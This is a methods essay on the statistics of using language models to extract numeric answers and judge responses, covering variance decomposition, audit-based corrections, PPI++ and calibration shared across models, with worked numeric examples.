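Researchers can test their checks by planting errors. Wu and colleagues planted 19 in a set of extracted values, 16 of them in fields that the later calculation used. Two of those 16 got through a check that accepted a value if either its quotation or the second model supported it. Both were omissions, so the quotations were genuine but incomplete. MedVision's quoted-span check would have the same weakness. Requiring the two models to agree stopped all 16 errors without rejecting any correct set of values. But planted errors only show whether a check catches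 mistakes that someone has already thought of.

### How much of the variance comes from extraction

A researcher can separate random extraction error from real variation by collecting several responses to each question and extracting each response several times. Let $W$ be the variance among repeated extractions of one response, averaged over all responses. Let $B$ be the variance among the responses' average values, calculated within each question and then averaged over questions. With $K$ extractions per response, $B$ still contains extraction noise of $W/K$, so

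$$\text{response variance} = B - \frac{W}{K}, \qquad \text{extraction share} = \frac{W}{B - W/K + W}$$

Suppose 100 giraffe responses, each extracted three times, give $W = 6$ and $B = 27$ in millions squared. The response variance is 25, and extraction accounts for 6 of the total 31, or 19%. Collecting more responses would then reduce the variance of the mean more than repeating extractions would. The variance of the mean is 0.27 with 100 responses extracted three times each, and 0.10 with 300 responses extracted once each.

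One wrong extraction could produce almost all of that $W$. If the three extractions of one response are 40 million, 40 million and 40, their variance is 533, which adds 5.3 to the average over 100 responses. The researcher should therefore look at the individual disagreements as well as the percentage. $B - W/K$ can also be negative by chance, in which case researchers usually report it as zero, as *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) does for judges' scores.

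*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used this design for grading instead of extraction. It collected three sets of responses from each model and had a panel of language models grade each set three times. Squaring the reported standard deviations shows that grading accounts for about 10% of the variance between runs for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 29% for Claude Opus 4.7. These estimates are very rough because they come from only three sets of responses. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeated judging of the same item accounted for 44.7% of the variance in scores, but that variance also includes differences between questions. Extraction should usually be less noisy than the grading in either paper.

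Messing suggests starting with a pilot of about 180 model calls, which costs less than a dollar and should be enough to identify the largest source of variance. But even if extraction contributes only a small share of the variance, it may not be accurate. For example, an extraction model that always drops the word "million" has a $W$ of zero. Using several extraction models reveals the differences between them, but Zhu and colleagues point out that any bias they all share becomes part of the average.

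### Correcting a mean and a variance

Human readings can correct for both random and consistent errors. Suppose there are $N$ responses with recorded values $R_i$, and a person reads a random $n$ of them and finds the stated answers $S_i$. The corrected mean is the recorded mean plus the average difference in the audit:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{audit}} (S_i - R_i)$$

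In a random sample, the average difference between the stated and recorded answers (stated minus recorded) is an unbiased estimate of the average difference over all $N$ responses. Adding it to the recorded mean therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the mean stated answer, whatever kind of mistake the extraction model makes. Blanks have no recorded value to correct, so the auditor should treat them as a separate group and read all of them if possible.

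The corrected mean has two sources of uncertainty. The $N$ responses are only a sample of what the answering model might have said, which contributes $\sigma_S^2/N$, where $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the stated answers. The audit covers only $n$ of them, which contributes $\sigma_D^2(1/n - 1/N)$, where $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the differences $S_i - R_i$. For any set of responses, the second error averages zero over all the audits that could have happened. The two errors are therefore uncorrelated and their variances add:

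$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_S^2}{N} + \sigma_D^2\left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{N}\right)}$$

For example, suppose 1,000 giraffe answers have a mean of 40 million and a standard deviation of 5 million, and the extraction step records 2% of them as 40. The recorded mean is then 39.2 million. If people check 200 of the answers and find four of these errors, the average difference between their readings and the recorded values is 0.8 million, and adding it to the recorded mean gives 40 million. The table gives the standard error of the corrected mean for this and other kinds of error. Using the 200 human readings alone would give a standard error of 0.35 million.

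| Extraction errors | Standard error of the corrected mean |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 million |
| 2% of answers wrong by 5 million | 0.16 million |
| 2% of answers recorded as 40 | 0.39 million |
| One answer in 1,000 recorded as 40 billion | 80 million |

The correction more than halves the uncertainty compared with using the human readings alone when the extraction model's errors are small, but does slightly worse than the human readings alone when the errors are larger. In the last row, the correction is useless because no single study would get the right answer, even though the possible results average out to it. The audit has an 80% chance of missing the error, which leaves the mean at 80 million with no sign of a problem. If the audit includes the error, the corrected mean is minus 120 million. The researcher has to find and replace the extreme values before applying the correction to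 the rest.

The same method works for the mean of the squares, also called the second moment, which gives a corrected variance:

$$\hat{m}_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{audit}} (S_i^2 - R_i^2), \qquad \hat{\sigma}^2 = \hat{m}_2 - \hat{\mu}^2$$

In the example with 2% of answers recorded as 40, the recorded variance is 56 and the corrected variance is 25, the true value. However, the corrected variance depends heavily on how many errors the audit includes. With five errors instead of four, it would be 17, and with eight it would be −7. Its standard error is about 14, which is too imprecise to be useful with an audit of 200 readings. The share of answers above a threshold is easier to correct because each difference can only be −1, 0 or 1. If half of the misread answers fall on the wrong side of the threshold, the audit adds only about 0.6 percentage points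 of uncertainty.

### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians call this kind of correction prediction-powered inference. A refined version, PPI++, also decides how much weight to give the recorded values:

$$\hat{\mu}_\lambda = \bar{S}_{\text{audit}} + \lambda\left(\bar{R}_{\text{all}} - \bar{R}_{\text{audit}}\right)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the corrected mean above, and $\lambda = 0$ uses only the human readings. PPI++ chooses the value that makes the variance smallest. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human readings the combined data are worth:

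$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2(1 - n/N)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between human and model values. When the extraction model records 2% of the giraffe answers as 40, $\rho^2$ is about 0.43 and the best $\lambda$ is about 0.44. The 200 human readings then give about as much precision as 305 would alone, so even this faulty model helps somewhat when its values get less weight.

Arawjo found that a model judge's good agreement with people does not make its uncorrected scores safe for statistical tests. In simulations with rating scales, false positives, or findings of a difference that didn't exist, were most likely when standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a level that researchers often call "almost perfect". One explanation is that agreement can stay high even when a judge has a small, consistent bias, which a large sample then makes statistically significant.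 Tests that used the correction kept the false positive rate close to the intended 5%.

The advice to correct scores even when agreement looks good should apply to extraction too, but the recommended sample sizes probably don't. Arawjo suggests at least 30 human labels per condition, which makes sense when judges often differ slightly from people. If an extraction model is right 99% of the time, 30 readings have a 74% chance of containing no errors, and the correction would then treat the model as perfect. When a sample contains no errors, Arawjo proposes adding two artificial items per condition, one slightly too high and one slightly too low. This adds some useful caution on a five-point scale, but it would have no practical effect on a count of giraffe spots, where the smallest possible error is one spot.

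UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* describes another approach, a Bayesian regression with a term for whether a person or a model did the grading. Researchers can use it to estimate the grader's effect while answering their main research question. In an extraction study, the regression could include a separate grader effect for each answering model, which would directly measure how extraction error differs between models.

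### Calibration shared across models

Auditing one answering model and applying the same correction to the others would save a lot of reading. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this for judges that mark answers right or wrong. The standard correction uses the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the judge accepts a share $\hat{p}$ of a model's answers, the model's estimated accuracy is

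$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{J}, \qquad J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. If $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the same for two models, the estimated difference between them is the difference in their acceptance rates divided by $J$. The correction therefore makes the error larger when the judge accepts a higher share of answers from the worse model than from the better one.

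Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. The correction shared by both models used human labels for Qwen's answers only.

| Judge | True lead of Gemma 3 | Raw verdicts | Shared calibration | Separate calibration (PPI++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 4.8 points | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.8 points | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

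Shared calibration made Gemma 3 appear 22 to 33 points less accurate than Qwen, with confidence intervals that excluded zero, when Gemma 3 was actually more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, so a calibration based on one model's answers was badly wrong for the other's. Separate calibration correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead. PPI++ is more robust because it gives a poor judge less weight and relies more on the human labels. Checking for differences in $J$ beforehand is useful but not sufficient, because on mathematics questions the difference wasn't statistically significant, yet shared calibration still produced a false lead of 5.7 to 8.9 points for Qwen.

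Numerical extraction has no sensitivity or specificity, and an additive correction doesn't divide by $J$, so using the same correction for every model should not magnify an error in this way. But it can leave two models in the wrong order. Suppose one model's estimates average 40 million and another's average 39.5 million. The first model often writes "million" in words, which the extraction model sometimes drops, so its recorded mean is 39.2 million. The second model writes out all its digits and has no extraction errors, so it now appears to give higher estimates. Adding 0.8 million to both means leaves the gap unchanged. Auditing each model separately and correcting only the first restores the right order.

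### Whether an audit is worth the cost

Critics object that an audit may take more work than the extraction model saves. For a small study, they are probably right. If a person needs half a minute per response, reading 600 responses takes five hours, and reading everything is simpler than sampling and correcting. The objection also has some merit when a study has many groups. Fifteen models in two conditions make 30 groups, and reading 200 responses from each would take 50 hours.

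Auditing can save a lot of labor on large datasets. With 10,000 responses and a $\rho^2$ of 0.98, an audit of 200 gives about the same precision as 5,000 human readings. If $\rho^2$ is only 0.43, the same audit matches about 350 readings. Auditing therefore saves the most labor when the extraction model is good, but the researcher can't know whether it is good without reading some responses.

The size of the audit should also depend on the claim. In the donation-bet study by Betley and colleagues, an error rate of 3% could change the bias score by at most about 0.06 with a fixed threshold. Roughly 100 error-free readings for each model and bet direction would therefore have been enough to rule out extraction error as the explanation for the large gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6. For a claim about means or variances, the researcher would also need to read the extreme values.

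If an audit reveals a fault, such as the rejected bare numbers in the window question, the researcher can correct the extraction prompt and extract all the saved responses again, which is usually much cheaper than collecting new ones. They then need a fresh random sample to measure the new error rate because, as Arawjo warns, a prompt adjusted to fit the audited responses will look more accurate on them than it is on the rest.
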